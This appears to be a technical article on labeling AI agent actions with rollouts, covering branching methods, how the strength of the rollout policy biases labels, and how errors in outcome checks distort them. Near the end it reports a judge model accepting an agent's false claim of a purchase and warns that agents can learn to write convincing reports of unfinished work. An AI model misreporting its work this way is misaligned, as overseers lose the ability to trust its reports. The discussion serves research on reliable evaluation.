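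Counting results also overstates how many live steps BPO takes, since a branch from the middle of a run covers only half of it. If the 12 branches started halfway on average, the 13 results would take as many live steps as seven whole runs. The reported training times support this. BPO reached GRPO's final score with 39% fewer updates on average and in 33% to 39% less time, so an update seems to have taken about as long with either method.

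The comparison with VinePPO is less fair. Kazemnejad and colleagues run several rollouts from every state of a training run, while the version in this test had eight value rollouts for eight runs, at randomly chosen states. BPO therefore beat a version of VinePPO with far fewer rollouts than the original method uses.

With the budget fixed at about 13 results, two siblings per branch point scored 64.8, four scored 67.8 and eight scored 67.9. According to the paper's theory, two siblings at as many states as possible should be best. He et al. attribute this mismatch to the minimum distance between branch points, which limits how many states the method can use.

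BPO also gives credit to steps before a branch point. Each receives the advantage of the backbone's action at the branch, reduced by 5% for every step in between. This is hard to justify from the theory because, if the backbone's action and its siblings come from the same policy, the backbone's advantage averages zero in every state, good or bad. On average, the copied credit therefore doesn't indicate whether the earlier step led to a good state. Yet leaving it out lowered the scores by 1.8 to 2.4 points, and the paper doesn't explain why.

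### What an imperfect restore does to siblings

The proofs rely on He and colleagues' untested assumption that the restore is perfect. In BPO, a restore error would affect the siblings unequally, because the backbone continued in the original environment and only the others started from a restored copy.

Suppose every action has a 0.5 chance of success, but the restored copies lose a cookie, which lowers the chance there to 0.3. With four siblings, the backbone's action gets an average advantage of +0.2 and the other three about −0.07 each. Training would then favor whatever the agent did first. Li and colleagues' comparison of a finished run with one restored branch has the same weakness. They limit it by training only on tasks that behaved consistently over three reruns.

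A labeler can avoid the problem by also running the backbone's action from the restored state, which takes one more rollout per branch point. If all siblings are then missing the same cookie, the error largely cancels when they are compared. It wouldn't cancel in the change in label between two steps, because those labels come from different snapshots and the damage may affect only one of them.

### Entropy and other rules for choosing states

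He and colleagues tested five ways of choosing branch points on WebShop, all with four branch points and four siblings.

| Branch points | Score |
|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 60.8 |
| Random | 64.5 |
| Evenly spaced | 65.2 |
| Highest entropy | 67.8 |
| Largest differences according to a separate value model | 68.4 |

Branching at random steps scored about two points higher than the unbranched control, and choosing steps by entropy added another three. At the lowest-entropy steps, the sibling actions are nearly identical, so rollouts to compare them are wasted. Entropy came within 0.6 points of the value model, which is a reference point rather than a practical option because it needs its own training. The test covers one environment, where an agent chooses between a few clicks.

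Entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, though some providers don't reveal them. But it measures uncertainty about words. A model may assign similar probabilities to "I'll open the seat map" and "Let me open the seat map" and then click the same button either way.

*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (CBPO; Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses entropy only to find candidates. It scans the whole response, including the reasoning before a tool call, and limits how many branches can come from one run or one position. It then calculates the standard deviation of the results among siblings with the same prefix, which is 0.5 for two successes out of four and zero if all results agree. A large standard deviation increases the size of the siblings' credit, and a small one reduces it.

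Wang and colleagues trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models to answer questions with a search engine and a Python interpreter, using 16 rollouts per question for each method. On five mathematics tests, CBPO averaged 66.0% with the smaller model and 69.3% with the larger, compared with 62.1% and 65.6% for GRPO. Without the spread, the smaller model's average fell by 3.0 points. About nine tenths of that drop came from two 30-problem tests, where it amounts to four problems in total. The method branches only the conversation and restores no environment, so these results don't show how well it would work on a website with a cart.

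To choose where to branch, Li and colleagues multiply entropy by a weight for the type of action. File edits get the highest weight, general shell commands a lower one, focused tests a small one, and plain reading zero. Their method branches at up to four steps per run and tries one alternative action at each. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% of the issues after this training, compared with 36.7% after GRPO training of the same duration. Similar weights would suit a ticketing site, where confirming a payment matters more than scrolling.

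Chai and colleagues measure disagreement between actions instead of entropy. At each state of a successful expert run, the agent samples N = 8 actions without executing them, and the program counts how many samples $n_j$ fall on each distinct action j. The disagreement is the probability that two samples differ:

$$D=1-\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Rollouts branch at states where D, the chance that two actions picked at random from the eight sampled are different, exceeds 0.45. Five clicks on one button and three on another give a D of 0.54, which is enough to branch, while a split of six and two gives 0.43, which is not. Differences in wording alone don't count as different actions, and the rule needs no token probabilities.

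They compared this rule with the one in *PivotRL* (2026), which trains agents at selected steps of existing runs. *PivotRL* selects states by the variance of their rewards, keeping those where some sampled actions get a reward and others don't. Its abstract reports accuracy on coding tasks competitive with training on whole runs, with a quarter of the rollout turns. But its rule skips a state where all eight samples fail, even if the agent tried five different things, because the rewards don't vary. Chai and colleagues argue that such states are still worth training on, because a later sample may succeed.

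In their test, agents trained on single steps from the chosen states and then attempted new tasks. On MobileGym, both rules selected about 8,200 training samples, and the agents solved 48.8% of the tasks with disagreement and 45.7% with reward variance. Training on every state reached 50.0% but took 38,400 samples. On CUA-Gym-Hub, disagreement led by 52.1% to 47.5%, which is about three of the 60 test tasks, but both rules kept almost as many samples as training on every state.

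All of these rules miss confident mistakes. If the agent wrongly clicks "Cancel booking" every time it sees the page, entropy and disagreement are close to zero, and all the siblings fail.

### Letting a model read the failed run

SPROUT, Liu and colleagues' coding framework for restarting failed runs, can find some mistakes the agent made confidently because it uses the details of the failure. The agent's own model reads each failed run along with the task's test output and lists states from which the run could be recovered. In a second call, the model compares all failed attempts, picks the states to restore and writes the first new action for each. The instructions favor late states, which preserve more work, as long as they come before the decisive mistake.

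The table shows how many tasks Qwen3.8-27B solved in at least one attempt. The three benchmarks contain 113, 89 and 51 coding tasks.

| Method | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.2% | 49.4% | 62.7% |
| Four attempts from the start | 71.7% | 66.3% | 88.2% |
| Branching at high entropy | 71.7% | 76.4% | 90.2% |
| SPROUT | 78.6% | 89.9% | 94.1% |

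SPROUT also used about half as many tokens on DeepSWE as branching at high entropy did. But the comparison changes both the choice of state and the written first action. The earlier restart tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, also on DeepSWE, partly separate their effects. Without the written action, the model solved only about seven percentage points more tasks than the 42.5% it averaged in a single attempt. When it saw only that a run had failed, not which tests had failed, it solved 53.1% of tasks instead of 85.8%.

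In many of the chosen states, a good action probably exists, but the agent rarely finds it alone. Four siblings sampled from the agent's policy would mostly fail and show no contrast. A labeler can add the written action as a fifth sibling to show that success was possible, but should keep it out of the baseline because the agent didn't sample it. Rollouts from the written action also benefit from whatever the model that wrote it learned from the tests.

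If the model reads earlier failures before branching again, the later branches depend on the earlier ones. This helps it solve tasks because it learns from every failure. It solved 91.2% of the tasks with eight rounds of one branch each, compared with 76.1% with eight branches in one round. But the share of successes among dependent branches is not a mean label.

| Rule | What it needs | What it misses |
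|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Token probabilities from the recorded run | Confident mistakes; it also picks states where only the wording varies |
| Action disagreement | About eight sampled actions per state | Confident mistakes; differences that the matching rule ignores |
| Reward variance | A reward for each sampled action | States where all samples fail |
| Model reading failed runs | Failed runs and details from the outcome check | Mistakes in successful runs; errors the model misreads |

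States chosen by any of these rules are not typical of the run. Labeling only high-entropy states will probably overestimate how often an agent's actions lower its chance of success. Labeling a random sample of states in the same way corrects for this. For training agents that click, disagreement between actions seems a reasonable default rule because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on wording.

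### Comparing two fixed continuations

Some methods remove the noise from the rollouts instead of averaging it out. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which creates training data for agents that use tools, records one run and restores selected states along it. At each state, it compares the recorded action with two sampled alternatives. After the action being compared, the model continues with its most likely output at every step. With B branch points and K actions at each, the method needs at most 1 + B(K − 1) complete runs.

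If the environment is deterministic, one run per action is enough, because a second would be identical. The result is 0 or 1 for that one continuation, so an action from which the agent usually succeeds gets a 0 if the most likely continuation contains a mistake. These labels are good enough for collecting preference pairs in bulk, but they don't estimate the chance of success under normal sampling.

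### Varying the start and the length of the rollout

In their October 2026 study, Chai and colleagues also change how far the agent continues from a restored state. They reason that an agent that almost never solves a task learns little from complete attempts because nearly all of them fail, while an agent that nearly always solves it wastes time repeating steps it has mastered.

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent learns single actions at the states with high disagreement. In the second, it attempts each task four times from the start, and the share of successes determines how it trains.

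- Below 25%, it continues to learn single actions.
- From 25% to 75%, it runs eight rollouts from the last chosen state of the expert's run to the end of the task. Once enough of them succeed, the starting point moves one chosen state earlier. (The paper gives the required share as above 0.75 in one place and above 0.5 in another.)
- Above 75%, it makes two complete attempts at a time and learns from them only if their results differ.

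The middle mode also produces a mean label, because the share of successes in the eight rollouts estimates the value of the state. But the expert reached these states, so the labels don't cover situations that the agent's own mistakes create.

The full method needed 56% to 61% less interaction with the environment than GRPO applied to whole runs. The table shows the average success rate on new tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

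| Training | MobileGym | CUA-Gym-Hub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Imitating the expert runs | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| GRPO on whole runs | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Second stage only | 47.9% | 55.8% |
| Both stages | 50.2% | 57.9% |

The evidence that the method reduces interaction is stronger than the evidence that it improves success. On MobileGym, the full method beat simple imitation by two points on 128 tasks. Its seven-point lead on CUA-Gym-Hub is more convincing, but was measured on 60 tasks. The method also depends on successful runs from much stronger models, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra, and the smaller model's interaction count doesn't appear to include those runs.

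The one-step stage labels the agent's action 1 if it matches the expert's next action and 0 otherwise. Computing this label takes no rollout, and the environment doesn't have to carry out the action. But the label measures agreement with one expert, not the chance of success. If the expert opens the seat map and the agent first filters for adjacent seats, the agent gets a 0, although its route may work just as well. A click that the agent could undo at once also gets the same 0 as one that cancels the booking.

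The matching rule is also loose. Two clicks match if they are within 5% of the screen's width and height, so neighboring buttons can count as the same. Any two typing actions match, whatever the text, so an agent that types Friday where the expert typed Saturday gets a 1. Disagreement between those two entries would be zero, so the selection rule may never choose that state. For a labeling job, the program should at least compare the typed text. Rolling out a sample of the actions that didn't match the expert's would show how many still lead to success.

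## How a weak rollout policy distorts the labels

A rollout label estimates how often one particular policy succeeds after an action, not whether the action was right. A good action gets a low label if the rollout policy is weak and fails later for unrelated reasons, and a bad action gets a high label if the policy is strong enough to recover from it. Running more rollouts doesn't fix either problem.

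This does no harm if the rollout policy is the agent that the labeler wants to understand. It causes problems when someone treats the label as a judgment of the action itself, or uses one policy's labels to train or judge a different agent.

### A weak policy can reverse the order of two actions

Suppose an agent has to find a jazz concert with wheelchair seats for under 40 dollars. It can open the site's advanced search form, which has twelve fields, or browse a long list of events. The form leads straight to the right concert, but only if the agent fills in the fields correctly. Browsing is slower but needs little skill.

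| Rollout policy | Success after opening the form | Success after browsing the list |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 40% |
| Strong | 90% | 60% |

With eight rollouts per action, the list gets a higher label than the form under the weak policy about 88% of the time, and with 100 rollouts it almost always does. An agent that learns from these labels will avoid the form. If that agent is strong, its success rate falls from 90% to 60%.

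Both rows are correct for the policy that produced them. The weak policy should browse the list because it can't use the form. With enough rollouts, an any-success label gives both actions a 1 here, so it loses their order instead of reversing it.

### Small errors add up over long tasks

Suppose the rollout policy makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step, and a single wrong choice ruins the task. With 20 steps left, it succeeds in about 12% of its attempts (0.9^20). If the action to be labeled is a mistake that halves the chance of success to 6%, the sample-size formula for comparing two actions gives about 350 rollouts, or about 7,000 live steps, for each action.

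The same mistake is much easier to detect with a more reliable policy, or closer to the end of the task.

| Steps left | Success at 90% reliability per step | Rollouts per action to detect a halving | Success at 99% reliability per step | Rollouts per action to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 41 | 95% | 10 |
| 10 | 35% | 96 | 90% | 13 |
| 20 | 12% | 348 | 82% | 18 |
| 40 | 1.5% | about 3,100 | 67% | 31 |

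Real agents recover from some errors, so their chances fall more slowly than this. The pattern still explains why labels for early steps are often the least informative. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says that rollout labels are generally less accurate on initial steps. It also says that the estimates can be too pessimistic, causing a search guided by them to discard reasoning that would have led to the right answer.

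### Tasks that the policy almost never solves

On a hard task, most labels are zero whatever the agent does. If the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts from every state of a twenty-step run, and each state gets eight rollouts, all 160 rollouts fail in about 85% of such runs. A sensible action then gets the same label as one that ruins the run. A reward model trained on these labels learns that the task is hard but learns nothing about the actions.

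Jiao and colleagues may have run into this problem. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on pairs of solutions that differed in their final answer. It then solved 50.6% of school mathematics problems and 16.0% of competition problems. When they added pairs ranked by a process reward model, which had learned from rollouts, the school result rose to 52.8%, but the competition result did not improve (15.7%). They suspect that Gemma-2B was too weak at competition problems for its rollouts to give useful estimates. A stronger model with 7 billion parameters improved from 46.3% to 46.8% on the competition problems, which fits their explanation but is too small a gain to confirm it.

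### A strong policy can mask a mistake

In the booking example, the chance of success fell from 0.75 to 0.25 when the agent clicked "Cancel booking". A stronger policy might close the cancellation form in nearly every rollout, so the click would lower its chance of success only from 0.98 to 0.95. If the label comes from eight rollouts, all eight would succeed after the bad click about 66% of the time, giving a label of 1. Telling 0.98 from 0.95 reliably takes about 580 rollouts per action.

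If the strong policy is also the agent that people will use, the small drop correctly measures how much the click lowers the chance of success. But if the labels are meant to correct the weaker agent that made the click, they miss a mistake that lowers that agent's chance of success by 0.5.

### Why labels from a weak policy can still help

The policy improvement theorem is a good defense of rollout labels. Let π′ be a policy that in every state takes the action with the highest $Q^\pi$, the action value under the rollout policy π. Then π′ succeeds at least as often as π from every state. The proof replaces π's choices with those of π′ one at a time.

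1. The state value V is the average of Q over the actions that π might choose, and the highest value in a set is never below the average. An agent that takes the highest-Q action now and follows π afterwards therefore does at least as well as π.
2. The same argument holds in the next state. Taking the highest-Q action there too can't lower the chance of success.
3. Repeating this until the task ends replaces every choice of π with a choice of π′.

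In symbols, with $s_1, s_2, \dots$ for the states that π′ reaches,

$$V^\pi(s_0)\le\max_a Q^\pi(s_0,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_1)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^\pi(s_1,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_2)\big]\le\dots\le V^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

If the weak policy in the concert search opens the form half the time, its state value is 0.25. Always browsing the list raises this to 0.40, and better choices on the later pages can raise it further. The labels are therefore useful for improving the weak policy, even though they rank the two actions in the wrong order for a strong one.

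The argument also holds if the agent only picks the best of a few actions that it proposes itself, since the best of several samples is on average no worse than one sample. Zainullina and colleagues did this with coding agents. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 complete runs to predict Q, without rollouts from intermediate states. At each step, the agent proposed four actions and took the one with the highest predicted value. On 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of an agent built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16.2% to 26.8%. In backgammon, Tesauro and Galperin had earlier found that rollouts improved base players of widely varying strength, including the simple network that nearly caught up with TD-Gammon.

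### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes exact values. If every label is off by at most ε, the action with the highest label can be worse than the best action by up to 2ε, and over T steps these losses can add up to 2εT. With ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound on the loss is 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 1. In practice the loss is usually much smaller, but choosing the highest label favors actions whose labels are too high. Zainullina and colleagues saw something similar when their agent chose actions by predicted value. The average prediction for failed runs went up, and they conclude that the value model would need repeated retraining on such runs.

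The guarantee also compares π′ only with π, so a weak policy may remain weak after the improvement. It doesn't cover a different agent, such as the strong agent in the concert example, which loses 30 percentage points by following the weak policy's ranking.

Finally, π′ takes the best action in every state, whereas an agent fine-tuned on labels only becomes more likely to do so. Training may also change the agent's behavior on pages that the labels never covered. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a trained agent improves.

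Some experiments suggest that a value or reward model can help an agent whose runs it was not trained on. The value model of Zainullina and colleagues was not trained on any runs by GPT-4o, yet it raised GPT-4o's success rate on the same 50 issues from 22.0% to 27.2%. But GPT-4o was not much stronger than the Qwen agent there, so this is weak evidence that a value model transfers across a large difference in skill. AgentRM's transfer from a small agent to a much larger one is better evidence, although its reward model hurt another agent on one set of tasks.

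### Checking IPR's labels against a page score

Xiong and colleagues tested directly whether their rollout labels ranked actions correctly in WebShop, the simulated online store. They needed a judgment of each action that didn't come from rollouts. WebShop already scores the product that the agent buys:

$$f=f_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{\text{matching attributes}+\text{matching options}+[\text{price within the limit}]}{\text{required attributes}+\text{required options}+1}$$

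$f_{\text{type}}$ measures how well the product's type matches, and the bracket is 1 if the price is low enough and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to buy a small purple tank top with a classic fit for under 50 dollars. A tank top that meets every requirement except the size scores 3/4. A dress shirt scores about zero because its type is wrong.

Following earlier work, they extended this score to whole pages. Each action in WebShop leads to a definite page, so the page's score also serves as the action's score.

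- A page of search results gets the score of the best product on it.
- A product page gets the highest score that any choice of options would give.
- The order confirmation page gets the score of the product as selected.

They then paired actions taken from the same state and counted how often the rollout labels and the page score agreed on the better one, using only pairs whose two labels differed by more than 0.35. Agreement reached 82% for the best combination of rollout policy and number of rollouts. With equal numbers of rollouts, Llama-2-13B gave the most accurate labels. It also scored highest at shopping of the four fine-tuned models, averaging 62.2 against 58.5 to 61.2 for the others. Five rollouts per action did about as well as larger numbers.

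This is useful evidence that a better rollout policy gives better labels, but the 82% probably overstates the accuracy of the labels that IPR trained on. In training, the WebShop margin was 0.01, so the training pairs included many small differences that the test left out. The test pairs also compared an expert's action with the agent's, and a pair qualified only if the expert's action had the higher label. A rule that always prefers the expert's action would therefore agree with the page score on exactly as many of these pairs as the labels did. Comparing the labels with that rule on all pairs, including those with small differences, would show how much the rollouts added.

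The page score is also based on the best product and the best options, so it reflects how well a perfect shopper would do from that page on. A weak agent may do better from a page with one mediocre product than from a page where the ideal product sits among fifty others. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the policy's weakness, which would also explain why using more than five rollouts helped little. The four models were close in skill, so the test gives little evidence about a policy that almost always fails.

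### Newer comparisons of weak and strong rollout policies

Two studies of math solutions compared rollout labels from several models with human judgments of the steps. In *SCAN* (2025), Ding, Shi and colleagues used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, and ran eight continuations from each step. They counted the first step from which all eight failed as the error. They also had each model attempt every problem 16 times from the start.

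When a model seldom solved a problem from the start, its rollouts often placed the error too early, because the model failed even after correct steps. When the stronger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mislabeled a problem that it usually solved, it typically placed the error too late, because it kept reaching the right answer after a wrong step until the errors had piled up. For the Llama model in the same comparison, late placements were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems. Overall, labels were most accurate on problems that the model solved often.

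Xie and colleagues (2026) compared any-success labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with human labels. Accuracy is the share of steps where the two labels agree, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The last column shows F1 after correcting for repaired mistakes, as explained below.

| Model that ran the rollouts | Accuracy | F1 | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
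| Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Math-7B | 64.6% | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| 7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| 14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| 32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters labeled no better than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. To correct for mistakes repaired during a rollout, another model checks whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly revises the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This correction raised F1 by 13 to 16 points for the general-purpose models and by 3 to 7 for the mathematics models, which suggests that repaired mistakes accounted for much of the difference between them.

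This finding is compatible with the WebShop result, where the better shopper gave better labels, because the two tests measure different things. Xiong and colleagues compared pairs of actions, while Xie and colleagues asked whether a single step was correct. A wrong step still has a high action value if the policy usually repairs it.

Training a reward model on such labels as if they were judgments of the steps can lower accuracy. Xie and colleagues used a reward model trained on uncorrected labels to choose among eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. Its choices were right 71.5% of the time on average over four benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model's single most likely answer. With corrected labels, the reward model's choices reached 74.7%. In one example, the reward model trained on uncorrected labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481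 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3.

This correction makes sense for finding an agent's wrong clicks. But if the goal is to choose the action from which the agent is most likely to succeed, the label should include recoveries, because removing them would make a harmless detour look like a serious mistake.

### Letting a stronger model finish the task

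Replacing a weak rollout policy with a stronger model helps with long and hard tasks, because more rollouts succeed and the labels can differ. It can also put the form and the list in the right order. However, the labels then describe the stronger model and may hide mistakes that the weaker agent couldn't repair.

The best rollout policy is usually the agent that will finish the task in use. For training, a somewhat stronger policy makes sense, since the agent should improve. Labels from a much stronger policy may train the agent to start things it can't finish. If the weak agent learns to open the search form but not to fill it in, its success rate falls from 40% to 10%.

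The stronger model also has to continue from a context that another model wrote. This context may contain a tool-call format that the stronger model doesn't normally use, or a plan that it would never have made. If the weak agent has written "Saturday is sold out" after misreading the page, the stronger model may believe it and give up, which lowers the label of a click that was fine. IPR reduced this problem because its rollout policy had already learned from expert runs in the same format.

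A labeler can measure how much the seed agent's recorded context affects the labels by running two sets of rollouts on a sample of states. One set starts from the recorded context, and the other starts from the task, the list of past actions and the current page, without the seed agent's reasoning. If the success rates differ much, the labels depend on how the context is written as well as on the state. Neither version is always right. For example, if the seed agent's reasoning caused the failure, the rollouts without it leave out the cause.

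### Using several policies

*What Makes a Good Move?* mentions two older training methods that differ in which policy continues after a decision. AggreVaTe estimates the cost of a decision by letting an expert finish, and LOLS evaluates decisions under both a reference policy and the learned one. The combined label in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* also draws on two models.

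Averaging the labels of several policies is risky because it can hide disagreement between them. In the concert search, the labels from the weak and strong policies average 0.5 for both the form and the list, although the policies have clear but opposite preferences. It is better to store a separate label for each policy. Pairs of actions that both policies rank in the same order are safer to train on. For pairs they rank differently, someone has to decide which agent the labels are for.

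A reward model can also learn from several policies without averaging over them. Zainullina and colleagues put the policy's name in their value model's prompt, so the model could predict different values for different agents in the same state. GPT-4o was missing from the training data, so they entered a new name for it, and the model had to extrapolate how that agent would do.

Ding and colleagues try to make labels from different models comparable by dividing each label by the model's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. They do this for the steps near the first predicted error. The division corrects for a model's overall strength, but it can't fix a reversed order because it divides both labels in a state by the same number. The cap can also erase the difference between two labels. In the booking example, the success rate from the start was 0.5, so the labels for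 opening the account menu (0.5) and opening the Friday booking (0.75) both become 1.

Their other precaution carries over better to agents. They label only problems that the model solves often enough when it starts from the beginning. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the only source of rollouts, a reward model trained this way scored 56.8 on locating errors, compared with 56.5 for one trained on a large set of human labels. Adding data from two other models raised the score to 59.1 but also nearly doubled the amount of data. A weak policy can produce useful labels if the labeler keeps it to tasks it can solve.

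### Making the task easier for a weak policy

If no stronger model is available, a labeler can shorten the remaining task by taking a successful expert run and labeling its last few steps first. The labeler can leave the earlier steps until the agent has improved. In the table above, detecting a mistake with five steps left took 41 rollouts per action instead of 348. Chai and colleagues also start near the goal, but as a training method. The drawback of using expert runs is that they contain few of the agent's own mistakes.

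Hints can also raise the success rate. In the SPROUT experiments, one written turn based on the earlier failure raised it substantially, and a tutorial helped the desktop agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested. For labeling, the hint has to be the same after every action being compared, and it should help with the later steps, not the choice itself. A note that the date field expects the day before the month might raise the weak policy's success after opening the form from 10% to 70%, and so correct the ranking of the actions. A note that the concert is on page 7 of the list would bias the comparison toward browsing.

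If the rollout policy is given a hint, the label describes the policy with that hint. An agent that won't have the hint when deployed has a lower chance of success than the label suggests, and a strong hint can hide mistakes just as a strong policy does. It is therefore worth storing the exact text of the hint with the labels and running a small sample without it.

### Relabeling as the agent improves

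The labeler can repeat policy improvement by labeling with the current agent, training it and labeling again. After the first round, the weak agent in the concert search browses the list. If training also teaches it to fill in forms, its success rate after opening the form might rise to 80%, and the next labels would rank opening the form first. But the agent has to keep trying the form occasionally, because otherwise no rollout will show that the action's value has changed.

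Because IPR's rollout policy stayed frozen, its labels continued to reflect the agent as it was before training. Relabeling everything after each round takes as much compute as the original job. It takes less to relabel a random sample, for example 5% of the steps, and redo the rest only if many pairs have changed order.

Xie and colleagues revise labels without new rollouts. They train a reward model on the labels and compare its score for each step with the label. If the two differ by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, then train again. After three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average score for locating errors was 57.4, compared with 44.3 for a model trained once on the corrected labels.

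This works only if the reward model is right more often than the label when they disagree. Xie and colleagues rely on their correction to remove most of the wrong labels first. In an agent data set where a weak policy has produced thousands of misleading zeros on one kind of page, the reward model would learn the same bias, and the method would not correct it.

### Signs of the bias in a finished data set

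The best single indicator is the success rate of the rollouts from the start of each task. Ding and colleagues treat a rate of up to 25% as low and 75% or more as high. If many tasks fall in the low group, zeros on those tasks are weak evidence that a step was bad. The labeler can check this in minutes if the data set includes these rollouts, and otherwise has to run them.

Successful seed runs are a second check on the rollout policy. Success was possible from every state in such a run, because the seed agent did succeed. A label of zero there means that every rollout failed even though the seed agent succeeded from the same state. Some zeros are due to chance, since a policy with a 30% chance of success fails all eight rollouts about 6% of the time. But if a third of the labels on successful runs are zero, the policy is too weak to label the data.

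Averaging the labels separately for each number of steps left also helps. If the averages in successful runs are about 0.12 with 20 steps left, 0.35 with 10 and 0.59 with 5, they match what a policy that is 90% reliable per step would produce. Most of the rise in the labels then comes from the task getting shorter. Comparing raw labels from different points of a run would make late actions look better than early ones just because fewer steps remain.

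Reading the failed rollouts often shows where the policy is weak. If most rollouts after good early actions fail on the same seat map because the policy can't operate it, the early labels mostly measure its skill with seat maps. Grouping the labels by type of action can also reveal weaknesses. For example, if every action that opens a form has a low label, the policy may be bad at forms.

To find which kinds of mistakes a strong policy masks, a labeler can insert an obvious error, such as choosing the wrong date, into a successful run and start rollouts from the state after it. If the label barely drops, similar errors elsewhere in the data won't show up in the labels either.

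The most direct test is to label about 100 pairs of actions again with a stronger policy and count how many pairs change order. Some will change by chance, so the labeler also needs to repeat the original policy's rollouts on the same pairs. If 15 pairs change order with the original policy and 40 with the stronger one, the extra 25 are probably due to the difference between the policies. Reading those pairs by hand shows which skills the weak policy lacks.

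## What a label inherits from the outcome check

The outcome check scores every rollout, so its errors affect the labels even when the rollout policy is suitable. If the script on the ticketing site stores seat 7 as "07" and therefore rejects correct orders for that seat, the labels fall at every step from which the agent might buy it, although the agent did nothing wrong.

### How errors in the check change a label

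Let a be the share of truly successful runs that the check passes, and b the share of truly failed runs that it passes. A perfect check has a = 1 and b = 0. If the rollout policy truly succeeds with probability p after some action, a rollout can pass in two ways. It can succeed and pass, with probability ap, or fail and pass anyway, with probability b(1 − p). On average, the mean label is therefore not p but

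$$q = ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, a true success rate of 0.7 appears as 0.59 and one of 0.3 appears as 0.31. For two actions with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the b in front cancels:

$$q_1 - q_2 = (a-b)(p_1-p_2)$$

The check multiplies every gap in success rate between actions, and so every advantage, by a − b, which is 0.7 here. The true gap of 0.4 becomes 0.28. The order of the actions stays the same as long as a is greater than b, but a smaller gap takes more rollouts to detect. With a perfect check, telling success rates of 0.75 and 0.25 apart took 12 to 15 rollouts per action. With this check, the rates appear as 0.625 and 0.275, and telling them apart takes 28 to 31 rollouts per action.

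False passes distort the any-success label more, because a single one is enough to turn it into a 1. After "Confirm cancellation" in the booking example, no rollout can truly succeed. If the check passes 10% of failures, the chance that at least one rollout passes is 57% with eight rollouts and 81% with 16, so a label of 1 no longer shows that success was still possible.

A labeler who knows a and b can reverse the formula:

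$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

This also divides the standard error by a − b, so the corrected label is about 1.4 times as noisy. If none of eight rollouts passes, the corrected value is −0.14. The correction is therefore more useful for averages over many steps than for single labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applied the correction while training models on mathematics, with artificial errors at the same rates of 10% and 20%. Qwen and Llama models trained on the corrected rewards did better than those trained on the uncorrected rewards, and on average over six benchmarks they came close to models trained with an error-free check.

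*Rate or Fate* (2026), a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning with faulty checks, shows that the same factor, a − b, controls learning from final results. As a − b shrinks, the signal that separates correct answers from incorrect ones weakens. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to prefer wrong answers.

All of this assumes that a and b are the same for every run. In practice, a check often works perfectly on one task and not at all on another. If a fifth of the tasks have a check that no correct run can pass, a is about 0.8 on average, but the labels on those tasks are all zero and no formula can recover the true values from them.

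### Error rates of checks for web tasks

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed measurements for web agents. The paper covers 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, and six experts decided from the screenshots, actions and reasoning whether each run had succeeded. As a consistency check, a second annotator judged one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first verdict on 89.3% of them. Lù and colleagues then compared the experts' verdicts on 1,106 of the runs with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks and with language models acting as judges.

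| Check | Share of passed runs that truly succeeded | Share of true successes passed (a) | Share of failures passed (b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | about 4% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | about 13% | 0.70 |

The paper gives the first two columns of numbers. The values of b follow from those columns and the experts' overall success rate of about 27%.

The rules missed 44% of the successes, often because of small differences in the answer. When a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, the check required the name alone and rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park. A rollout policy that always answers in sentences would fail every rollout of that task.

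GPT-4o missed fewer successes than the rules but passed about three times as many failures. It tended to accept the agent's own account. In one run, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The judge preserves more of the gap between two actions than the rules do, as measured by the factor a − b. Its false passes are still more dangerous than its missed successes, because an agent can learn to write convincing reports of work it hasn't done.

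The rules' errors also differed between agents. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The rules gave success rates of 25.6% and 29.5%, reversing the order. A labeler who used the rules to choose between the two models as rollout policies would probably have chosen the worse one.

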